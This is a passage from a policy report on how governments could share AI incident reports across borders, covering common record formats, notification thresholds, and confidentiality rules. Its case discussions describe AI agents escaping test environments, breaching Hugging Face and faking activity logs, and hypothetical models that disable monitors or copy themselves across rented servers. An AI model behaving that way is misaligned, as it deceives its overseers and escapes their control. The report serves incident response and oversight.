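Adoption seems to be at an early stage. FIRE is not binding, and the FSB does not collect reports itself. The clearest sign of official interest comes from the Bank of England. Its 2024 consultation paper, as quoted by GFMA, described the bank's draft template as designed to be "as interoperable as possible" with future regimes such as FIRE. The EU published its own binding form for financial firms two months before FIRE was ready. That form, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents* (2025), also uses three stages of reporting and the same international code for identifying firms, so mapping between the two should be fairly easy. The BIS summary of February 2026 explains how authorities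 can adopt FIRE in full or in part, but does not name any that have. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to review adoption.

FIRE is good evidence that authorities and companies can agree on a detailed format in under two years, but it gives little reason to expect that authorities will use it. The FSB suggests that banks can use FIRE to translate between existing forms even if no jurisdiction adopts it. Governments dealing with AI have an easier start because there are only a few reporting systems for frontier models, and all are new enough to change without much difficulty.

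### Four events under four definitions

Suppose officials want to record four events. The first is the Hugging Face breach. In the second, someone copies a frontier model's weights, but nobody has yet seen the copy in use. In the third, a developer using a model for its own programming work finds that the model switched off a monitor and altered its activity logs to hide this. In the fourth, a criminal uses a public model to find a way into a hospital's network and shuts the network down, and a patient dies because the ambulance has to go elsewhere.

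| Event | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | OECD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI notified the AI Office; lawyers dispute whether it had to | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Probably below the threshold, since the definition is the same | Incident; also a serious hazard |
| Stolen weights, no known harm | Within 5 days under the code of practice; doubtful under the Act itself | Not reportable | Not reportable | From hazard to serious incident, depending on the reading |
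| Model deceives its developer in internal use | Probably not reportable, since nobody was harmed | Within 15 days, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Hazard or serious hazard |
| Hospital attack aided by a model, one death | Probably within 10 days, if the model's help led to the death | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Serious incident, if the model's help led to the death |

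None of the four incidents is clearly reportable everywhere. The hospital attack falls outside the American definitions because a person directed it, nobody stole the weights, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. If an agent had carried out the same attack after escaping its developer's control, the death would have made it reportable in both states. The common record therefore needs to show whether a human was in charge of the agent, because each authority needs that fact, and not just another authority's verdict, to apply its own law.

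Officials should be especially careful with grades that share a name. The OECD and the EU both use the term "serious incident", but the OECD requires a serious violation of rights, while the EU definition can cover any breach of the relevant obligations. A converter that copied the label across would sometimes misclassify incidents without anyone noticing.

The OECD's incident monitor has already produced a mistake of this kind. In its first entry on the breach, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the software classified the compromise of Hugging Face's systems as disruption of critical infrastructure. If an official copied that label into an EU record, the breach would seem to belong in the code's two-day category, which is for serious and irreversible disruption, although nothing known about the breach supports putting it there.

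### How California and the EU handled the breach

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The Office's spokesperson also told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That reading is fair for loss of control, which counts only if someone dies or is injured.

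The case is less clear for deception, which doesn't require an injury. Mission Local notes that, according to METR's report, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. California excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not trying to make them falsify logs. Officials would then have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. They could reasonably have answered no, since the damage was modest, or yes, since hundreds of agents that attack a company together and hide what they did are close to what lawmakers were worried about.

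In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, though people disagree about whether it had to. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues that it probably didn't. Küsters cites the AI Act's exemption for testing before release and says the duty to report applies to providers of models already on the market.

This argument works for the unreleased prototype but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe and that its provider has to report serious incidents. OpenAI released Sol in the same month as the breach, so the exact dates may matter. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. An incident that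 involved only a prototype would fit the exemption much more easily.

Even if the Act applies, OpenAI could argue that the harm to Hugging Face's property was not "serious". The reporting duty depends on two uncertain conditions, and public debate has mostly concerned one of them.

The AI Office may soon have to take a position on whether OpenAI was required to notify the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested more. Until the Office or a court decides, a common record should state that OpenAI notified the EU and that its duty to do so is disputed.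 Recording the notification as a "serious incident under EU law" would treat the dispute as settled.

### One event, several records

A shared database could easily record the Hugging Face breach as several events. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI had reported it to the AI Office. When OpenAI took responsibility, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two official files could therefore be open on the same event, one listing an unknown attacker and the other naming OpenAI as the developer.

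Duplicates can also contradict each other. The OECD monitor's entry of 21 July describes a breach in which no customer data was stolen, and has the severity grade "AI incident". A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) describes data exfiltration in the same breach, adds harm to human or fundamental rights, and gives no severity grade. Anyone counting rights violations would include or omit the breach depending on which entry they found.

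The remedy is the shared incident number proposed above for the report form, but FIRE's version needs changing. In FIRE, each bank supplies its internal incident number, and every supervisor can group the bank's reports by it. This works because the same bank writes all of them. In an AI incident, the victim and the developer may each report without knowing about the other, and their internal numbers will not match. The channel should therefore issue its own number for the event and list each reporter's number under it.

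Officials will sometimes link the wrong reports. They should keep the reports separate and connect them through the event number, so they can undo a mistaken match without taking apart a merged text. A second, higher-level number could connect related events. For example, OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, and outside researchers say they also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. With two levels of numbers, an authority could count these and the Hugging Face breach as three events or as one long episode, and other authorities could tell how it had counted them.

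### Clocks that do not match

Different deadlines make duplicates harder to spot. In the earlier example of a model that escapes and causes a death, the developer's reports to New York, the EU and California could arrive up to 12 days apart. In a database sorted by arrival date, they would look like reports of three separate events. California's report, the last to arrive, could also be the most out of date if the developer just sends a copy of what it wrote for New York.

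A common record should sort events by when they happened, because that doesn't depend on any jurisdiction's law. FIRE has fields for when the incident occurred, when the bank detected it and when the bank reported it, as well as for resolution, closure and the next update. The AI record needs at least the times of the event's start, its last known activity and the report, plus a version number for the text. The date on which a legal deadline began can stay with the authority that enforces it.

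Time zones matter too when deadlines are short. At 5 pm on 2 March in San Francisco, it is 2 am on 3 March in Brussels. Times in FIRE include the offset from universal time, so software can put reports from different places in the right order.

### Blanks read as "no"

California's form has no field for the number of people affected. If a converter leaves that field empty in the common record, a program that adds up victims will probably treat the blank as zero. FIRE has the same weakness in two fields. If a bank leaves the critical services field blank, the service counts as non-critical for every recipient. An empty downtime field can mean either that there was no downtime or that the question did not apply.

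An AI incident record should never use a blank field to convey information. Besides "no" and "unknown", it needs "not asked" for a question missing from the original form, "pending" for an answer due in a later report, and "withheld" for an answer the authority has but will not share. These distinctions help the recipient decide whether to follow up. For example, it makes sense to ask California for a fact it may not have thought to pass on, but not for one it never collected.

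Missing reports cause the same problem on a larger scale. A foreign official who found no Californian report on the Hugging Face breach might conclude that state officials didn't know about it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, so the lack of a report could also mean that a developer had failed to file one.

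The EU's files can mislead in the same way. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had no formal report. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had filed a report on the German wiki, but Euractiv wrote that it had not. The two may have been describing different dates, or one may have counted an informal notice as a report. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that the wiki fell below the EU's threshold anyway.

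The common record should list a status for each authority: formally notified, informally aware, judged below the threshold, or no information. Filling this in takes a few seconds and would prevent many wrong conclusions.

### Making the record machine-readable

Software can catch many of these errors if every field has a fixed format. The FSB published FIRE with a data model that defines each field precisely, and a sample version in XBRL, a standard language for digital business reports. It also wrote rules for checking whether a report is consistent. Under these rules, for example, a program would reject a final report on an incident that is still marked "open", or one that gives a detection date earlier than the date the incident occurred. The FSB suggests that, in the simplest setup, a bank could fill in the template in Excel and have a plug-in check it.

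AI has less to build on. Golpayegani and colleagues found that many classifications of AI risk exist only as text in papers, and that even MIT's large collection is a spreadsheet without the formal definitions software needs. Their own vocabulary is machine-readable and now part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared set of terms for describing compliance with data and AI rules. But they designed it for AI systems under the EU's AI Act and left out general-purpose models, so governments would have to add terms for things like stolen weights or the stage a model had reached.

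Converting national reports into a common record is a modest job for a form with 34 fields. A pilot with three or four authorities could begin with a spreadsheet, fixed codes for the answers and a few consistency rules, and move to something like XBRL if the number of reports justified it. A language model could suggest codes for the free-text parts, as the OECD's monitor does with news articles. An official should still confirm the type of event and any link to an existing event number, because the rules can detect an impossible date but not two plausible reports of the same attack.

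## Deciding which incidents to notify to other governments

Most incident reports can stay in the country that received them. If a bank's chatbot gives a few customers wrong advice about their mortgages, the bank's regulator can deal with it, and officials abroad would gain nothing from reading the report. A national authority therefore needs a notification threshold to pick out the few reports that other governments should see.

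### Urgent alerts and learning reports

Another government might use a report to act at once, for example by asking hosting companies to look for a stolen model. Or it might only learn from the report, for example by asking developers to check whether they rely on the same weak safeguard. These uses need different messages:

| | Urgent alert | Learning report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop harm that is under way or close | Prevent the same failure elsewhere |
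| Timing | Within a day | After the investigation |
| Certainty | Unconfirmed facts are acceptable if marked as such | The cause, as far as investigators could establish it |
| Main content | What is happening, when it was last active, what recipients should look for | Chain of events, failed safeguards, remedies |

If alerts and learning reports go through the same procedure, either the alerts wait for a finished investigation or the officer on night duty has to read long analyses of old failures. Most near misses belong in learning reports. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises an expert discussion held in London in December 2025, recommends mandatory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. But an authority can't pass on lessons from near misses it never hears about, which is another reason to require developers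 to report the more serious ones.

### The criteria proposed in April 2026

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, set out a full procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The authors work with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a non-profit. They drew 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as health, finance and aviation, and kept eight. An official goes through them in order:

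1. **Was AI a cause?** If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in the process while officials look for more.
2. **Is the system in scope?** The authors exclude no field of use, not even the military.
3. **Has an immediate trigger occurred?** If so, escalate.
4. **Is the incident part of a pattern?** If so, assess the whole group together.
5. **Is the harm severe?** If it reaches either of the top two levels of MIT's five-level scale, escalate.
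6. **Does the harm cross borders?** Escalate if two or more countries have confirmed harm. Also escalate if harm is spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it.
7. **Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others?** If so, escalate.
8. **Was it a near miss that could have been severe, with a fault that others may share?** If so, send an "alert".

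In this scheme, officials escalate an incident by calling for a joint international response. They can also send a milder "alert", which offers information or support and need not be urgent. They discard everything else.

The third criterion is the most useful. It covers three events, whether or not anyone has been hurt: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained; or a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Gomez and colleagues argue that in these cases there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer can see that someone copied its weights, but may never learn what the thief did with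 them. If the law requires a death or injury first, as California's does, the developer may never find out that the requirement has been met.

The sixth criterion needs a minimum severity. Read literally, it covers any confirmed harm in two countries, however slight. If a translation tool's mistake cost one shopkeeper in Spain and another in Portugal €20 each, officials would have to call for an international response.

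Gomez and colleagues tried their procedure on ten real cases. Five came out as "escalate", including a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to attack infrastructure in several countries. Two came out as "alert", including one in which security researchers took less than three minutes to get into a database containing about 1.5 million access tokens for a platform used by AI agents.

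The paper discards the other three cases, including the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets. That case was discarded for being military, although the paper's second criterion excludes nothing, so the paper's position on military incidents is unclear. Ten cases picked by the designers are enough to expose unclear rules like this one, but too few to estimate how often the procedure would go wrong.

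### Patterns of small incidents

Under the fourth criterion, officials look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and add up the harm. How far back they look depends on the cause:

- about 30 days if the incidents share something technical, such as a model or a software component
- about 60 days if they share a context, such as companion chatbots used by teenagers
- about 90 days if different models independently show the same behaviour

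The paper's main example is the wave of sexualised deepfakes that users made with xAI's Grok in January 2026, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The paper would rate a single image at level 2 or 3 and the whole wave at level 4 or 5, which is severe enough to escalate.

These periods are too short for frontier models. Several of the 2026 test incidents involving the contractor Irregular were more than 30 days apart, so an official following the rule could have treated them as unrelated. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a Russian influence campaign, whose parts investigators connected only months or years later. The EU's rules for financial firms use a rolling six-month period and require firms to check for patterns every month. An AI channel could start with that period and let officials reopen old cases when new evidence connects them.

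Some harms occur continuously. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A widely used chatbot will have such users in many countries every week, so a notification rule based on cross-border harm would always be met. One proposal is to agree on a baseline and escalate only when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible, but developers measure these problems in different ways and no common baseline exists. Until one does, such harms fit better in learning reports.

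### What officials need to know in time

A trigger is useless if the people who apply it don't have the facts. The table adapts the authors' analysis to the main kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Facts needed | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | The conversation; what the user did next | Developer; police and intelligence services |
| Stolen weights | Access logs; signs of a copy in use | Developer; hosting companies and intelligence services |
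| Loss of control | The agents' activity; whether the shutdown worked | Developer; victims |
| Pattern of incidents | Reports from several developers, with causes | An authority with access to the common record |
| Harm in several countries | Confirmed harm in each of them | National authorities; victims |
| Campaign run by a state | Links between websites, accounts and sponsors | Intelligence services; journalists |

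Data sharing between developers would help identify patterns, but it would not reveal every campaign. Three of the four incidents in the Russian case left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Authorities would need an arrangement with their intelligence services before such a case arises.

The wording of a trigger also affects how quickly people can apply it. Few engineers could tell overnight whether an incident breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) suggests agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. For loss of control, a substitute could be that an agent has connected to a system outside its approved list and the developer has not confirmed within an hour that every copy has stopped. An engineer on duty can check both conditions without a lawyer.

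### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. They began in 1969 with six diseases, and amendments later cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a later revision extended them to any potential public health emergency of international concern. Governments made that change because new diseases kept appearing. A list of AI event types will likewise need a provision for events that nobody has foreseen.

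The current version dates from 19 September 2025, according to WHO, the UN's health agency. Its text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), and *Global Public Health Security* explains the test for notification. The process works like this:

1. Each state has a contact office that WHO can reach at any hour.
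2. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires notice.
3. For other events, officials ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?
4. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment.
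5. If officials know too little to answer, the state should consult WHO anyway.
6. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. The state concerned then has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

The Director-General of WHO decides later whether the event is an international emergency. The state only has to judge whether it may be one, which is much easier to do on the first day.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the four questions on 175 past outbreaks and similar events. One investigator applied the questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that were, but also 80 of the 129 that were not, so almost two in three notices would have been unnecessary.

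The investigator's answers matched the experts' view in 96% of cases on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but in only 58% on unusualness and 50% on seriousness. The investigator applied the rules more rigidly than a health ministry would, and the pattern may not hold for AI incidents. Still, the results are a reason to base an AI test mainly on whether an incident can reach other countries, and less on officials' judgment of how serious or unusual it is.

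### Why states notify WHO late

The 24 hours start only when a state has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. In a compilation of amendments published by WHO (2023), India, New Zealand, the United States, Russia and Malaysia all proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment. The text the World Health Assembly adopted in 2024 has no such limit.

States have also missed existing deadlines. On 31 December 2019, WHO noticed a public statement from Wuhan about cases of unexplained pneumonia. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020 and received a reply on 3 January, one day after the one-day deadline.

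Sometimes a state doesn't report an incident because it hasn't detected it. The West African Ebola epidemic spread for about three months before Guinea identified it in March 2014. The reference article *International Health Regulations* describes a review of seven major reports on the epidemic. All seven listed poor compliance with the Regulations as a major reason for the slow response, and agreed that countries' assessments of their own readiness were inadequate and needed outside checks. States now report to WHO every year on 15 capacities, such as disease surveillance, but Gomez and colleagues point out that nothing similar exists for AI.

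Fear of the consequences is harder to fix. Governments hesitate to notify others of an incident if they expect other countries to close their borders to them or stop buying their goods. The fear is reasonable. After South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a government reports an incident at its leading AI developer, other countries could likewise suspend the company's products.

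Internal approval can take time too. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the contact office to get sign-off from the health ministry, but the office must still notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a listed disease. It may talk to WHO earlier if it strongly suspects one. An AI authority could copy both rules, so that time spent getting ministers' approval counts towards the deadline and officials can give an informal warning first.

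### The nuclear convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers' contaminated shoes had set off radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It has 136 parties, according to OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

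A state has to notify others when all these conditions hold:

- The accident involves a listed facility or activity. The list in the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) includes reactors, fuel and waste facilities, and the transport of radioactive material.
- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
- The release has crossed a border or may do so.
- It could matter for radiological safety in another state.

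The state must then immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when, and follow up with information that helps them limit the consequences. The Convention sets no deadline in hours.

As Gomez and colleagues note, this duty to notify depends on whether the release could cross a border, not on the nuclear severity scale. A serious accident that stays inside one plant need not trigger a notice. Severity still matters in the last condition, which concerns the effect on neighbouring states. The text in the Irish Statute Book uses the phrase "radiological safety significance for another State" but gives no figure for it, so the state that had the accident can decide that its neighbours are safe.

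In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The levels there were harmless to people, and no state reported a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. Reporting a release would have meant admitting an accident, and a state in that position can always argue that a harmless dose is below the threshold for notification.

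In both cases, radiation monitors abroad revealed what the responsible state had not reported. There is no equally dependable way to detect AI incidents from abroad. A hosting company may notice an unknown agent on its servers, but a stolen model running on private machines emits nothing that monitors in other countries could pick up. The country where the effects appear must therefore be able to report the incident itself. Under the health regulations, for example, a state that finds imported cases or contaminated goods should, as far as practicable, inform WHO within 24 hours, even though the outbreak is in another country.

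### A short test for frontier AI

A workable test for frontier models can combine the automatic triggers of April 2026, the few plain questions of the health regulations and the nuclear convention's attention to borders. It needs four questions:

1. **Is the event on the automatic list?** The list has three entries: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights of a dangerous model that may still be in someone's hands, and a frontier model or agent that nobody responsible for it can confirm they are able to stop. If yes, send an urgent alert, whatever the harm so far.
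2. **Is it serious?** Did it do serious harm, or would it have done so if one more safeguard had failed? If no, keep the report at home, but check it for patterns.
3. **Could it still harm people or systems in another country?** If yes or unknown, send an urgent alert.
4. **Could another developer or model have the same fault?** If yes, send a learning report. If no, keep the report at home.

The authority has 24 hours from receiving the first report, including time for any sign-off. This closes a gap in the health regulations, where the clock starts only after the assessment. When facts are missing, officials assume the worst outcome consistent with the evidence and lower their estimate later, as Gomez and colleagues recommend for harm that may be irreversible. They can correct or withdraw an alert at any time. They ask the same questions about a group of related incidents as about a single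 one.

The EU's cybersecurity law shows that such a timetable is realistic. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI alert could follow the same steps, and the final report could become the learning report.

### The test applied to two events

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model finds a flaw in the software that isolates it and tries to reach the internet. A separate network filter blocks the attempt, engineers stop the test within 20 minutes, and the logs show that nothing got out.

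The event isn't on the automatic list, because the engineers could stop the agent and did. It is serious, because only the filter kept a capable hacking agent off the internet, but it can no longer harm anyone abroad. Other developers might use the same isolation software, so the authority sends a learning report once the cause is clear. Gomez and colleagues' procedure would also produce its milder outcome, provided the averted harm would have been severe.

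One extra fact can change the result. If the same contractor is running similar tests for two foreign developers that week, with the same faulty set-up, the danger is still present and an urgent alert is needed under question 3. The message could be a two-sentence request to pause these tests and check the isolation software.

Suppose a hosting company in the Netherlands finds an unfamiliar program on rented servers. The program is a frontier model that is renting more machines on its own, and the same account has servers in Brazil and Japan. Nobody knows who started it, and nobody has reported any harm.

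The Dutch authority only needs to answer question 1, because nobody responsible for the model can confirm that they can stop it. It sends an alert within 24 hours, even though it may not know which developer made the model. Brazil and Japan need the account details to find the servers and preserve the evidence. Countries with frontier developers need a description of the model to ask each company whether it is theirs. A test that required confirmed harm would not trigger an alert at this stage, while the model could go on copying itself to new machines.

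The alert might be a mistake, since anyone may run an open-weight model on servers in several countries, and thousands of people do. If a customer comes forward the next day and shows that the program was an ordinary experiment under their control, the authority withdraws the alert, and a few officials will have lost a day's work.

### Where to set the line

If alerts like that one came every few hours, officials would stop reading them carefully. The OECD monitor's 2025 average was 324 incidents and hazards a month. If six of those mattered to other governments, and a test for AI incidents made errors at the same rate as the four health questions did in the study by Edelstein and colleagues, the test would catch nearly all six but also flag 62% of the other 318. Governments would receive about 200 notices a month, about 197 of them unnecessary.

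A stricter test might wrongly flag only 5% of the others, or 16 a month. If it also missed one of the six that mattered each month, officials would receive about 21 notices. These numbers are illustrative, partly because the monitor contains many deepfakes and few laboratory incidents, but they show why a loose test that works for rare events would not work for common ones. Edelstein and colleagues considered the false alarms acceptable only while states sent few notices.

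A threshold set too high also does harm, but the harm is harder to see. If governments notified each other only of incidents that the OECD would grade as serious, they would probably never have communicated about the Hugging Face breach. Under the four questions above, Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July would have led to an alert by the next day, because nobody could confirm that they could stop the agent. The attack was already public by then, but the alert would have given each authority a reason to ask the developers in its own country whether one of their agents was missing. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agent until 20 July.

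Urgent alerts and learning reports therefore need separate thresholds for notification. The list of incidents that automatically trigger an urgent alert should stay short, and governments should accept some false alarms because a missed incident could spread within hours. Governments can be selective about learning reports and combine similar incidents in one report, since a lesson about a faulty sandbox is still useful a month later.

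## Protecting trade secrets and national security information in shared reports

An authority that has decided to notify other governments must still choose how much of the report to send. The full text may contain facts that the developer, a victim or an intelligence service has good reason to keep private. Developers will put less into their next reports if the authority sends everything, but removing everything that anyone objects to will leave the recipients with a report they cannot use.

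### What a report can expose

| Information | Example | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | How the developer trained a model to work for days without supervision | The developer, because competitors could copy the method |
| Unfixed weaknesses | The software flaw through which an agent left its test environment | The developer, and everyone else who uses the software |
| Dangerous capabilities | An unreleased model's score on a test of weapons knowledge | The developer's government, and often the developer |
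| Customers and victims | The name of a hospital whose records an agent opened | The hospital and its patients |
| Evidence for lawsuits | An engineer's warning about a faulty monitor a month before the incident | The developer's lawyers |
| Intelligence sources | How an agency learned that a stolen model was running abroad | The agency |

Some of this information is sensitive only for a while. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it, whereas an intelligence source may need protection for decades. Other governments also need some of this information much more than the rest. They may need to know about a software flaw the same day, but they can do nothing useful with a training method.

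The engineer's warning is different because disclosing it would mainly hurt the company that ignored it. Keeping it secret would protect that company and disadvantage the people it harmed, so a safe harbour with clear limits is a better way to address companies' fear of lawsuits.

### European and Californian confidentiality rules

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Article 55 applies the same confidentiality rules to incident reports from frontier developers. *Recital 167* gives their purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

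Four of the rules matter for a sharing channel:

- Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it.
- An authority that received information in confidence from another authority must consult it before disclosing the information.
- Neither of these rules prevents EU authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings.
- The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. They first need an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and they must respect international and trade agreements.

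The last rule covers only confidential information, so the AI Office could tell any government that an agent has escaped if the message contained no secrets. The arrangement can also be multilateral, which would let one agreement cover every member of a channel. But the rule refers to "regulatory authorities", and Britain's AISI, which would make good use of a technical report, evaluates models but doesn't regulate them. An agreement would have to name a British regulator as the recipient or specify that AISI counts as a regulatory authority.

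The deletion rule could keep officials from recognising a pattern of small incidents, because they need the old reports to see it. The AI Office should therefore state from the start that it collects reports partly to look for patterns, and set a retention period long enough to find them.

Companies can also claim trade secrecy for information that doesn't qualify. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as an obstacle to enforcing the Act. Under EU law, a trade secret must be secret, commercially valuable because it is secret, and subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The date of a breach rarely meets that test, but a developer that marks every page "trade secret" forces an official to argue about each line. The report form could make developers mark individual fields and give a reason for each. The authority could then share unmarked fields without asking the developer.

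California's Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them with a records request. The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and developers' assessments of risk from internal use. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal reference site, only staff with a specific need may see reports related to internal use.

Officials who pass an incident report to a permitted American recipient must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they may still send the report. Foreign governments are not permitted recipients, so a California report would probably have to reach them through the federal government.

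The Act also requires an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated" information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Once a foreign ministry receives a copy of a report, that country's freedom-of-information law applies to the copy and California's exemption does not. Many such laws let officials withhold what another government sent in confidence, but members of a channel should check whether their own laws do before the first report arrives.

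### Classification and export controls

Governments can also classify information, which makes it a crime to pass it to people without clearance. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. It also allows them to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own account of an incident normally starts out unclassified. If the incident is a theft and an agency adds intelligence about the thief, the combined document becomes classified, and most foreign AI authorities can no longer receive it. Officials can avoid this by keeping the developer's account and the intelligence in separate documents.

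Sharing incident reports between countries may become harder as defence officials take a larger part in incident reporting. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design the process for companies to report to federal officials (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The Commerce Department already tests unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks under an agreement with the companies (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). If the new process sends reports straight into classified systems, somebody will have to write an unclassified version of each report before another country's authority can use it. It would be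 quicker for the developer to file that version itself.

Export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. An American official or company that emails a controlled design to a foreign official may need a licence, even if the sender and recipient are in the same building. Information that is already public is generally exempt. Few incident reports need to include a controlled design, but a report might include attack code that an AI agent wrote.

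The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their export controls, covers some technology for breaking into computers. In 2017 its members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, because the controls were hindering cyber defence. Governments could write a similar exemption for AI incidents.

Political caution may hinder sharing more than formal obstacles such as licences and classification rules. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A government prepared to intervene that strongly will want a say in what its agencies tell other countries about such models.

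### Sending different fields to different recipients

Most of these conflicts concern a few fields of a report, so an authority can share the others. Suppose an agent in Canada gets out of a test through an unknown flaw in isolation software that many developers use. The Canadian authority could prepare four versions:

1. The public learns that a frontier agent left its test environment, that the developer has stopped it and that nobody is known to have suffered harm.
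2. Every government in the channel also learns the dates, the model's name and stage, the kinds of safeguards that failed, and the signs of an intrusion to look for.
3. A smaller group of trusted governments also learns which isolation software has the flaw, so that they can ask their own developers to pause tests. The software's maker receives the technical details.
4. The full activity logs and the steps to reproduce the escape stay with the developer and the Canadian authority.

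An official under time pressure should not have to choose an access level for every field in a 34-field form. Governments could agree on a default for each field when they design the form, so that the official changes only the exceptions. Someone still needs to read the free text carefully, because a developer may restrict the field for the software's name and then mention the name in the description.

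### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams have a simple way to mark how far a message may travel. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by an international association of incident response teams, has four labels:

- **Red:** only the individual recipients may see it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organisation and with its clients, where those people need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
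- **Green:** recipients may share it with their community, but not on public channels.
- **Clear:** anyone may share it with anyone.

AI authorities could use these labels from the first day, since many of their cybersecurity colleagues already know them. They would need to settle a few definitions. For a team with national responsibilities, "clients" includes the organisations it serves, so an authority could pass an amber alert to the hospitals it protects. If nobody defines the "community" for a green message, the protocol's default is everyone who works in cyber defence, which is far too many people for most AI incidents.

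Traffic Light Protocol labels depend on the recipients' good faith. FIRST, which maintains the protocol, explains that the labels are not a formal classification scheme and are not meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. A red label would therefore not by itself stop a court or a records office from releasing a report. The channel would also need a written agreement that sets consequences for a government that ignores the labels.

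### The sender's veto

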